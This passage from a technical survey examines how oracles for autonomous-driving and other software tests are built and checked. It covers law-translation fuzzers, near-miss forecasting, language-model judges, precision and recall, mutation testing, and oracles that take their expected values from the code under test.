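The *cooperative* part of the search groups laws with similar fields, so a scenario that comes close to breaking one law can become a seed for another in the group. For example, scenarios that SLaFE had evolved for traffic lights helped it test the law against driving over a crosswalk when another vehicle has stopped behind it. Without this sharing, SLaFE never triggered a violation of that law.

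Liu and colleagues tested three Chinese and seven American laws. SLaFE found violations of all ten in about 51 minutes total. VioHawk, an earlier tool that also uses forbidden regions, found violations of nine in about 81 minutes. LawBreaker, which uses hand-written laws, found violations of two. Sharing scenarios cut the average number of simulations per law from 11.7 to 5.5.

To measure translation errors, two researchers agreed on the correct fields for each law and compared them with the model's output.

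| How the model translated the law | Laws translated correctly |
|---|---|
| One prompt, straight to the fields | 7 of 10 |
| One prompt, describing the scene before giving the fields | 1 of 10 |
| One prompt for the scene and one for all the fields | 3 of 10 |
| One prompt for the scene and several for the fields | 10 of 10 |

Liu and colleagues give much of the credit to the scene description, but adding it alone made the translations worse. Splitting the fields between prompts seems to have mattered more, although they didn't test the split without a scene description. The perfect score covers only ten laws and measures only the translations. It doesn't show whether Apollo was at fault for the violations that SLaFE reported.

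Ten people with a computer science background also rated the scene descriptions. They gave lower marks to the road users' states, mainly because some laws don't specify those states. The model filled these gaps from context and sometimes added irrelevant road users or gave a road user the wrong state.

### Learning what normal driving looks like

Where the law doesn't specify how a vehicle should behave, recordings of past driving can be used to define what is expected. One example is SelfOracle, an older monitor that *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri and Stocco, 2025) uses for comparison. SelfOracle trains an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it, on camera images recorded during normal driving. The network rebuilds unfamiliar scenes much less accurately than familiar ones, so a large reconstruction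 error serves as a warning. The tester sets the alarm threshold according to how many false alarms to expect in normal driving.

An unusual scene isn't evidence of bad driving, though. A monitor may flag a truck blocking the lane as unfamiliar whether the ego vehicle waits, passes carefully or is about to hit it. Fuzzers make this worse because they are designed to create unusual scenes, so a monitor may raise alarms even when the vehicle drives well.

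A monitor that learns normal behaviour from data can also accept faults that are common in that data. For example, if it learns speeds and braking times from a driving policy that always brakes 0.3 seconds late, it will accept late braking as normal. Training it on recordings of good human drivers would avoid that fault, but the monitor might then flag software for braking earlier than people do.

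Naziri and Stocco take a different approach with Foresee, which predicts misbehaviour from movement rather than familiarity. It looks for near misses in runs that ended without a failure:

1. It finds vehicles that came within 10 metres of the ego vehicle and pedestrians that came within 50 metres.
2. It checks whether their paths crossed the ego vehicle's. If not, it slightly changes the ego vehicle's speed and turning rate to see whether the two would then have come within two metres of each other.
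3. It ranks these moments by risk and cuts a clip of six or ten seconds around each of the riskiest.
4. It reruns each clip with small changes, such as a different vehicle model or steering angle for the nearest road user, and reports any collision.

Foresee therefore uses the forecast to choose where to fuzz and an ordinary collision check to give the verdict. When it tested the driving system InterFuser with ten-second clips and up to four risky moments per run, it selected about 274 moments and found 94 collisions. At least 65% of the selected moments produced no collision, so an oracle that flagged every near miss as a fault would have produced many doubtful reports.

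Naziri and Stocco also used SelfOracle and random choice to select the moments.

| How the tool chose moments to fuzz | Collisions with InterFuser | Collisions with Transfuser |
|---|---|---|
| Foresee | 94 | 28 |
| SelfOracle | 65 | 23 |
| Random | 33 | 21 |

Unfamiliar images were a useful sign of risk for InterFuser but barely helped for Transfuser. Fuzzing InterFuser at moments when its camera images were unfamiliar found twice as many collisions as fuzzing it at random moments. Fuzzing every second of InterFuser's runs found 233 collisions but took about 43 days. Foresee found 40% as many by fuzzing only a few moments in each run.

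Some of these collisions may not be the ego vehicle's fault. Foresee can give the nearest vehicle any steering angle the simulator allows, and a car that suddenly turns hard from the next lane could hit the ego vehicle even if the ego vehicle were driving perfectly.

### Asking a model to judge a run

A language model can also judge a run directly. There is little evidence on how well this works for fuzzed driving, and the closest large study uses recordings of human drivers. In *DriveJudge*, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026) collected clips in which people had scored badly on a standard set of driving rules. They asked human reviewers whether the driving was reasonable in context, then tested several automatic judges on 1,083 two-second clips, 23.3% of which showed unreasonable driving.

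The table uses AUC, the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen reasonable clip above a randomly chosen unreasonable one. Guessing gives 50%.

| Judge | AUC |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, asked directly | 48.6% |
| Gemini 3.1, asked directly | 56.6% |
| Standard driving rules | 57.7% |
| Classifier trained on the human verdicts | 58.4% |
| DriveJudge, larger version | 78.9% |

GPT-5.4 agreed with the human verdict on up to 76.7% of clips. Approving every clip would give the same agreement rate, because 76.7% of the clips showed reasonable driving. The comparison also puts the standard rules at a disadvantage, because the researchers chose clips that those rules had scored low.

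DriveJudge uses a model only to select which of seven rules apply to a scene. The rules include avoiding collisions, keeping to the lane and making progress. Ordinary code then scores the driving on each rule, and DriveJudge takes a weighted average of the scores for the rules that apply.

A careful driver who crosses the line to pass the stalled truck might score 1 for safety, 1 for progress and 0 for lane keeping. With equal weights, the average is 0.67, which fails if the pass mark is 0.7. If the model excludes lane keeping as inapplicable, the average rises to 1. Letting the model exclude criteria can also hide a fault, because a model that ignores progress whenever the lane is blocked will give a passing score to a car that waits for an hour. Even if the model did score progress, a two-second clip couldn't show how long the car had been waiting.

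In *VISOR*, Saurabh, Valle and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash as judges of robot arms. They used 1,032 simulated videos, half of which showed failures, and repeated the experiment ten times. Gemini recognised more of the successful runs, while GPT's pass verdicts were more often correct. Both models gave stable results, but their confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. A tester therefore can't rely on catching mistakes by repeating a question or by sending only the uncertain cases to a person.

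In a pilot with 24 videos, four open models classified every run as a success, so they detected no failures. Each still had an F1 score, a common measure of accuracy, of 0.667 out of 1, because the score treated success as the result to detect and the models classified all the successful runs correctly.

*VISOR*'s results were stable, as were those in *Evaluating Video LLMs' Understanding of Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving* (2026), where a language model marked other models' written answers about unusual driving scenes. Over five rounds of marking, the standard deviation of each score was at most 0.7 percentage points. GPT-5's answers scored only about 35% on average, so a judge built on GPT-5 might often misunderstand the scenes that a fuzzer produces. Newer models may do better on all these tests.

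A model can write a check once for the simulator to execute, instead of judging each run itself. *MANGO* (2026) does this for robot tasks. One model writes a condition for each basic task using functions that the simulator provides, and another looks for missing or misused functions. The resulting check reads object positions directly from the simulator, and a tester can inspect it before relying on it. In 65 of the 83 studies in Mughal and Bilal's review, the model produces something that another mechanism checks, while in 16 the model itself is the judge.

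### Model-written oracles for ordinary software

A study of ordinary software shows more clearly how model-written oracles fail. *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) covers ten widely used code libraries, such as Zlib, which compresses data. Three language models read each library's documentation and source code, proposed metamorphic relations, and added them to existing fuzzing programs.

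The models proposed 3,475 relations. After removing duplicates, two of the researchers checked the rest by hand and accepted 2,685. The models then wrote 12,351 fuzzing programs from the accepted relations, but about half of the programs were unusable because 1,744 didn't compile and another 4,379 failed a short trial. Nearly all the programs that failed the trial reported crashes in more than 0.01% of executions, which Qian and colleagues treat as a sign of false alarms.

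The remaining 6,228 programs triggered 1,528 distinct crashes in three-hour runs, compared with two for the original programs. Of the 1,528 crashes, 1,466 were failures of explicit checks, the kind that the new relations add. Some crashes may still be false alarms rather than bugs.

The 0.01% filter relies on the library being almost always right. If a library broke a correct relation in one execution out of a hundred, the filter would discard the relation and miss the bug. It would be useless for driving at AutoMT's violation rates of 9% to 28%, because it would remove relations that expose common faults along with incorrect relations.

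### Translation errors and gaps in the source

When an oracle based on a document gives a wrong verdict, the tester needs to know whether the document specifies the correct behavior. AutoMT's red-light relation is a translation error, because the handbook requires a stop and the relation doesn't. A tester can find this error by comparing the two texts and fix it by adding "stop" to the vocabulary.

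Other failures would remain even if the translation were perfect. One of the Chinese laws in SLaFE's tests forbids drivers who are overtaking from affecting vehicles in the adjacent lane. The text gives no limit for how large an effect is allowed, so a better model couldn't determine from it whether making another car slow by 2 km/h is a violation. Similarly, if a rule against crossing a solid line has no exception for a stalled truck, a better translation can't add one.

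Language models make the distinction harder to see because they can fill a gap without marking the addition. Suppose a model translates the line rule and adds "unless the lane has been blocked for 30 seconds". The exception may be sensible, but the 30 seconds came from the model. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about software documentation. If a model describes a program from faulty code, the description is no more authoritative than that code, even when the next model sees only the description.

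Comparing several translations can expose random mistakes, but models may also make the same guess about something the traffic rule leaves out. A more useful check here is one of AutoMT's validation questions, which is whether the rule mentions the road type, the change and the expected response. If the answer is no, the model may have added the missing detail. But AutoMT keeps the best-scoring candidate for each rule even if every candidate has problems.

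A tester could instead require the model to cite a sentence from the law for every condition and number in the formal rule. No sentence would support the 30 seconds, and a person could then accept it, change it, or have the oracle return no verdict when the lane is blocked.

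## Measuring how often an oracle is wrong

An oracle can give wrong verdicts even if every number in its rules comes from a law. To measure how often it does, testers have to compare its verdicts with correct answers. If they had correct answers for every run, they wouldn't need an oracle, so they use a limited set of runs whose answers they know or trust.

### Precision and recall

*Recall* is the share of real faults that an oracle reports, so missed faults lower it. *Precision* is the share of the oracle's reports that are real faults, so false alarms lower it.

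Suppose a fuzzer produces 1,000 runs, 20 of which contain a fault. The oracle catches 90% of the faults and wrongly reports 5% of the other runs as faulty.

| | Faulty runs | Good runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle reports a fault | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| Oracle passes the run | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Recall is 90%, but precision is only 18/67, or about 27%. Nearly three in four reports waste a developer's time. In general,

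precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f),

where p is the share of runs that are faulty, r is the recall, and f is the share of good runs that the oracle reports. If 200 of the 1,000 runs were faulty, the same oracle would produce 180 true reports and 40 false ones, for a precision of 82%. A precision figure therefore applies only to runs with a similar share of faults.

In the driver survey by Liang and colleagues, AutoMT's precision was 66% and its recall 61%, taking the drivers' judgements as correct. But the drivers considered almost half of the clips faulty, and AutoMT reported faults in 29% of the clips they considered fine. If only 2% of runs had faults and the error rates stayed the same, about 4% of its reports would be correct.

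Some published precision and recall figures measure how well a classifier predicts an oracle's verdicts, not whether those verdicts are right. In *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics*, Crespo-Rodriguez, Birchler and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to predict whether a car would drift out of its lane in a given test, and scored them against the verdicts of an out-of-lane check. They also selected 6,122 tests so that half were failures, which raises precision compared with a set where failures are rarer.

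Recall is harder to measure than precision. In the example, reviewing the 67 reports is enough to calculate precision, but the two missed faults are among the 933 passes. A reviewer who watches 100 randomly chosen passes has only a 20% chance of seeing at least one of them. This helps explain why several of the driving studies reviewed only the runs their oracles reported.

### How fuzzing can multiply false alarms

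When a fuzzer mutates reported runs to find more like them, false alarms can multiply too. Suppose it makes ten variations of each of the 67 reported runs. The 49 false alarms come from a badly chosen distance limit, so 90% of their variations trigger it again. The 18 real faults depend on precise timing, and only 30% of their variations reproduce them. The new reports consist of 54 real faults and 441 false alarms, so precision falls from 27% to 11%. Precision would rise instead if the real faults were easier to reproduce than the false alarms.

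Searching for difficult scenarios also produces more crashes that the tested car could not avoid. Li and colleagues argue that most methods for generating critical tests ignore limits such as how hard the car can brake, and they want even the hardest test to leave the car a feasible way to avoid a crash.

An oracle's error rate in ordinary traffic is a poor guide to its error rate in fuzzing. A better sample would come from the fuzzer's own runs, both early and late in the search, and would include runs that the oracle passed.

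### Four sources of correct answers

| Source | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Injected errors | Whether a check detects a fault that the tester caused | How the check handles borderline runs |
| A perfect oracle on a small problem | Exact numbers of false alarms and missed faults | Whether the failure condition is complete, or whether the results hold for larger problems |
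| Human audit | Whether verdicts match people's judgement | The right verdict when people disagree or make the same mistake |
| Mutants | Which changes to a program the oracle fails to notice | Whether those changes resemble real faults |

Kim and colleagues injected obvious errors, and Eniser and colleagues could calculate exact answers only for their simplified highway game. For larger systems or less obvious errors, testers usually rely on people or mutants.

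*RoboBugBench* compared its oracle's verdicts on robot repairs with independently assigned labels. The oracle rejected one of six correct repairs and accepted two of eight incorrect ones. With so few cases, the true rate of wrong acceptances could be anywhere from about 7% to 59%.

People can also struggle to recognise an oracle's mistakes. In *An Empirical Validation of Oracle Improvement*, Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues (2019) gave 33 students and six professional developers short Java programs containing *assertions*, conditions that should be true whenever the program reaches a certain line. Participants decided whether each assertion could raise a false alarm, could miss a fault, or had neither problem. Of their 234 answers, 29% were right and 22% were "don't know". The professionals did better, getting 17 of 36 right.

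Excluding "don't knows", 37% of the answers were right, hardly better than guessing among three options. The participants had to understand unfamiliar code in limited time, so they might do better at judging a video of a car. But the low score is a reason not to treat one reviewer's opinion as the correct answer.

### Mutants

In *mutation testing*, a tool makes many copies of a program, called *mutants*, each with one small deliberate fault, such as a minus sign in place of a plus. A test *kills* a mutant if it detects the difference from the original program. Some mutants survive because the tests are weak. Others, called *equivalent mutants*, survive because the change doesn't affect what the program does, and no general method can identify all of them.

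Jahangirova and colleagues use mutants to find faults that an assertion misses. One of their examples is a function that returns the larger of two numbers, a and b, with an assertion that the result is at least as large as both. A mutant returns −a where it should return a. If a is −1 and b is −110, the mutant returns 1, which is wrong but satisfies the assertion. Also requiring the result to equal a or b fixes the problem.

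OASIs finds false alarms by searching for inputs that make the assertion fail in the original program. A person must then decide whether the assertion or the program is wrong. In an early trial, one of the researchers used the tool to improve assertions in several code libraries, and the average share of mutants killed rose from 50% to 98%. In a later study of 29 other people, those with the tool produced fully correct assertions 33% of the time, versus 21% for those without it. *GAssert* (2021) also automates rewriting the assertions.

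*Towards Safety-Aware Mutation Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Shin, 2026) proposes altering the messages between modules instead of the code. For example, a mutant could delete a stalled truck from the perception module's output for one second. At 50 km/h, a car 60 metres from the truck brakes a second late but still stops in time. Shin calls this mutant *weakly killed*, because it changed the controls without affecting safety. If the car is 20 metres from the truck, it crashes, and the mutant is *strongly killed*.

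Simulators like CARLA complicate this, because the controls can differ between two runs even when the software hasn't changed. There is also little evidence that tests that kill simple mutants will catch more complex driving faults. Researchers have found support for that assumption in ordinary software, but Shin lists it as an open question for driving.

### Driving quality as an oracle

Jahangirova, Stocco and Tonella (2021), in *Quality Metrics and Oracles for Autonomous Vehicles Testing*, used mutants to build an oracle for poor driving that doesn't end in a crash. They collected 126 measures from studies of human drivers and kept 26 that suited a simulator with one car and no other traffic. Then 63 people rated short videos of driving by a neural network called DAVE-2 and by mutants that drove worse. The car's average distance from the centre of the lane was most strongly linked to the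 ratings. Agreement between raters was only fair in most groups.

The oracle passes a section of road if every chosen measure is within its limit:

m₁ ≤ t₁ and m₂ ≤ t₂ and … and mₙ ≤ tₙ.

If the tester allows no false alarms on the original network, the best limit for each measure is the worst value the network reached. Allowing a few false alarms lets the tester set stricter limits and catch more mutants. A solver searched for the limits that caught the most mutants.

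The researchers set the limits on DAVE-2 and its mutants, then tested the oracle on a second network, Chauffeur. They started with 100 mutants and excluded 39 that crashed or crossed a line, since ordinary checks would catch those. The table shows some of the results for Chauffeur and its 33 remaining mutants.

| Measures used | False alarms allowed on DAVE-2 | False alarms on Chauffeur | Mutants caught |
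|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 7% | 100% |
| 4 | 0% | 25% | 100% |
| 4 | 4% | 0% | 6% |
| 7 | 0% | 39% | 100% |
| 7 | 4% | 0% | 73% |
| 7 | 11% | 7% | 100% |

The 100% scores are less impressive than they look, because a mutant counts as caught if the oracle reports it on at least one section of the track. An oracle with 7% false alarms reports the original Chauffeur on two of the 28 sections, so the original would count as caught too. The best evidence comes from the oracle with seven measures that caught 73% of the mutants and raised no false alarms.

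Even that result may not carry over to a third network. With four measures, allowing one false alarm on DAVE-2 reduced the number of mutants the oracle caught from all 33 to two. Jahangirova and colleagues also identified the best combinations from the Chauffeur results, so an independent test would need another network. They count every report on a mutant as correct, although some mutants that never crossed a line may have driven acceptably.

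### When the expected value moves with the fault

Mutants can also expose an oracle that cannot detect a certain fault in any run. Canedo found such an oracle in an air traffic control simulator (*Oracles That Cannot Fail*, 2026).

Aircraft sometimes fly a *holding pattern*, a racetrack-shaped loop over a fixed point. Its width should be twice the aircraft's turning radius, and one of the simulator's tests checks that it is within 6% of this value. A mutant reduces the aircraft's speed from 230 to 200 knots. The turning radius is proportional to the square of the speed, so the loop shrinks to (200/230)², or 76%, of its proper width. The test passes even though this is well outside the 6% tolerance.

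The reason is that the test works out the expected width from the aircraft's actual speed, using the simulator's own function for the turning radius. The mutant has made that speed wrong, so the expected width shrinks by 24% too. If m is the measured width and e is the expected width, the test requires

0.94 ≤ m/e ≤ 1.06.

A fault that multiplies both m and e by k leaves their ratio unchanged, so a fuzzer could generate a million holding patterns without this test detecting it.

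Canedo calls an oracle *state-anchored* if its expected value comes from the code under test, and *specification-anchored* if it comes from published procedures or other values that the code can't change. The code under test can affect the comparison in four ways: it can supply the expected value, the tolerance, a quantity used to calculate the expected value (such as the aircraft's speed), or the starting scenario.

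Canedo found no case involving the tolerance, but the steering test by Tian and colleagues has this weakness because its tolerance depends on the network's own mean squared error. If a fault doubles every steering error and the tester recalculates the tolerance for the faulty network, the squared errors and the tolerance both quadruple, so every verdict stays the same.

Canedo measured the effect of anchoring with *property tests*, which generate many inputs and check that a general statement holds for each. Across four modules and 366 mutants, the property tests caught three mutants that the simulator's hand-written tests missed, while the hand-written tests caught 64 that the property tests missed. Anchoring explains only part of this gap, because some of the surviving mutants were in functions that the property tests never ran.

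Two experiments tested anchoring directly:

| Change to the oracle | Mutants caught before | Mutants caught after |
|---|---|---|
| Holding pattern: use the published speed instead of the actual speed | 13 of 46 | 21 of 46 |
| Signal dropouts: read the software's timer instead of timing them independently | 18 of 19 | 14 of 19 |

The first change recovered eight mutants without adding a check. The same three tests killed all eight, so the mutants are better seen as one fault counted eight times. The second change deliberately damaged a good oracle by making it rely on the software's own timer. The oracle was meant to check that the software ignores short dropouts in a signal but responds to longer ones, and after the change it no longer caught four mutants. Canedo had predicted the drop and named two of the four in advance.

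Taking a value from the code under test doesn't always matter. Canedo found six cases of this in three of the simulator's 12 property suites, and two of them accounted for 11 of the 12 mutants recovered by fixing all six. The effect also depends on which code is under test. One oracle compared a terrain warning with the aircraft's vertical speed. Fixing it recovered no mutants in the warning code, but three in the code that calculates vertical speed.

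An oracle for testing Autoware can safely read the car's position from CARLA, because CARLA and Autoware are separate programs. But it is unsafe for the oracle to take the car's stopping distance from the driving software under test. If the software calculates that it can stop in 7 metres when it really needs 14, and follows the car ahead at 8 metres, an oracle that uses the software's figure will pass it.

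All of Canedo's measurements come from one system, and Canedo was responsible for the code, the tests and the study, with help from language models. The algebra applies to any oracle, but the study can't show how common the problem is in driving tests. *TinyMonOS* (2026) describes a similar case in an operating system written by AI. One test kept passing despite a broken multiplication instruction because it used the same wrong formula to write data and to read it back.

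### Finding a missing rule

In a live session on Canedo's simulator, an aircraft flew a well-shaped holding pattern 8.5 nautical miles from the point it was supposed to circle. The tests passed because they checked the order of the turns and straight legs but had no rule about the aircraft's position. How could a tester find a missing rule like this before a user does?

One approach is to delete an existing rule and count the faults that the oracle no longer detects. No published study seems to do this systematically for driving oracles. However, *DriveFuzz* (Kim et al., 2022) lists the checks that detected each of 33 bugs, which is enough for a rough estimate.

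| Deleted check | Bugs that no other check detected |
|---|---|
| Collision | 10 |
| Immobility | 3 |
| Speeding | 1 |
| Other traffic violations | 1 |
| Failure to complete the trip | 1 |
| Lane invasion | 0 |

An oracle with only the collision check would have missed eight of the 33 bugs. Every bug that caused a lane invasion also caused a collision in at least one run, so the lane check found no additional bugs. But the two violations often occurred in different runs, so a shorter fuzzing campaign might have produced only the lane invasion. The count could also overstate the effect of deleting a check, because DriveFuzz stops at the first violation and a longer run might have triggered another check. Most importantly, the list contains only bugs that at least one check detected, so it can't be used to identify a rule that was missing from the start.

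A better experiment would start with faults found in other ways:

1. Collect faults from bug fixes, crash reports and passengers' complaints, and reproduce them in a simulator.
2. Record each run in full, without stopping at the first violation.
3. Apply the complete oracle. The faults it misses may point to missing rules.
4. Delete one rule at a time, apply the oracle to the same recordings, and count the faults it loses and the false alarms it no longer raises.
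5. Repeat the fuzzing with each reduced oracle, because the rules may also guide the search.

The results would depend on where the faults came from. Crash reports won't include a car that waited behind a truck for an hour, though complaints might.

Mutants can point to missing rules without a collection of known faults. In the part of Canedo's simulator that prevents mid-air collisions, 165 of 253 mutants survived both kinds of test. Many of the survivors changed how the software decides which aircraft climbs and which descends, and no test required the two aircraft to receive opposite instructions.

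Canedo wrote that rule, and the unmodified software broke it. The software could instruct two aircraft approaching different airports to both climb. The simulator's logs had not shown the problem because they recorded the instructions before a later step changed them. Canedo then used the official guidance to write a more specific rule and found a second defect. When neither aircraft had priority, the software sent the lower one up through the path of the higher one.

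A surviving mutant shows only that no test constrains a certain behaviour, so someone still has to decide whether a test should. If a mutant makes the car wait ten times as long behind the stalled truck and still passes, the tester learns that the oracle has no effective rule about waiting, but not how long a wait is acceptable.

Sometimes the recorded data are too limited for any rule to work. *RoboBugBench* tested its oracle with 11 sham repairs that hid a failure without fixing its cause. The oracle accepted all 11, along with five genuine repairs. A statistical comparison of the same recordings rejected four of the shams and none of the genuine repairs. A stricter version rejected seven shams but also one genuine repair. In at least one of the remaining cases, the sham repair did not change how the robot moved, so no rule based on movement could detect it.

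The same limit applies in the stalled-truck scenario. If the trace contains only collisions and the ego vehicle's position, no rule can detect that the ego vehicle forced an oncoming driver to brake hard. To make that detectable, the tester also has to record the oncoming car's speed.
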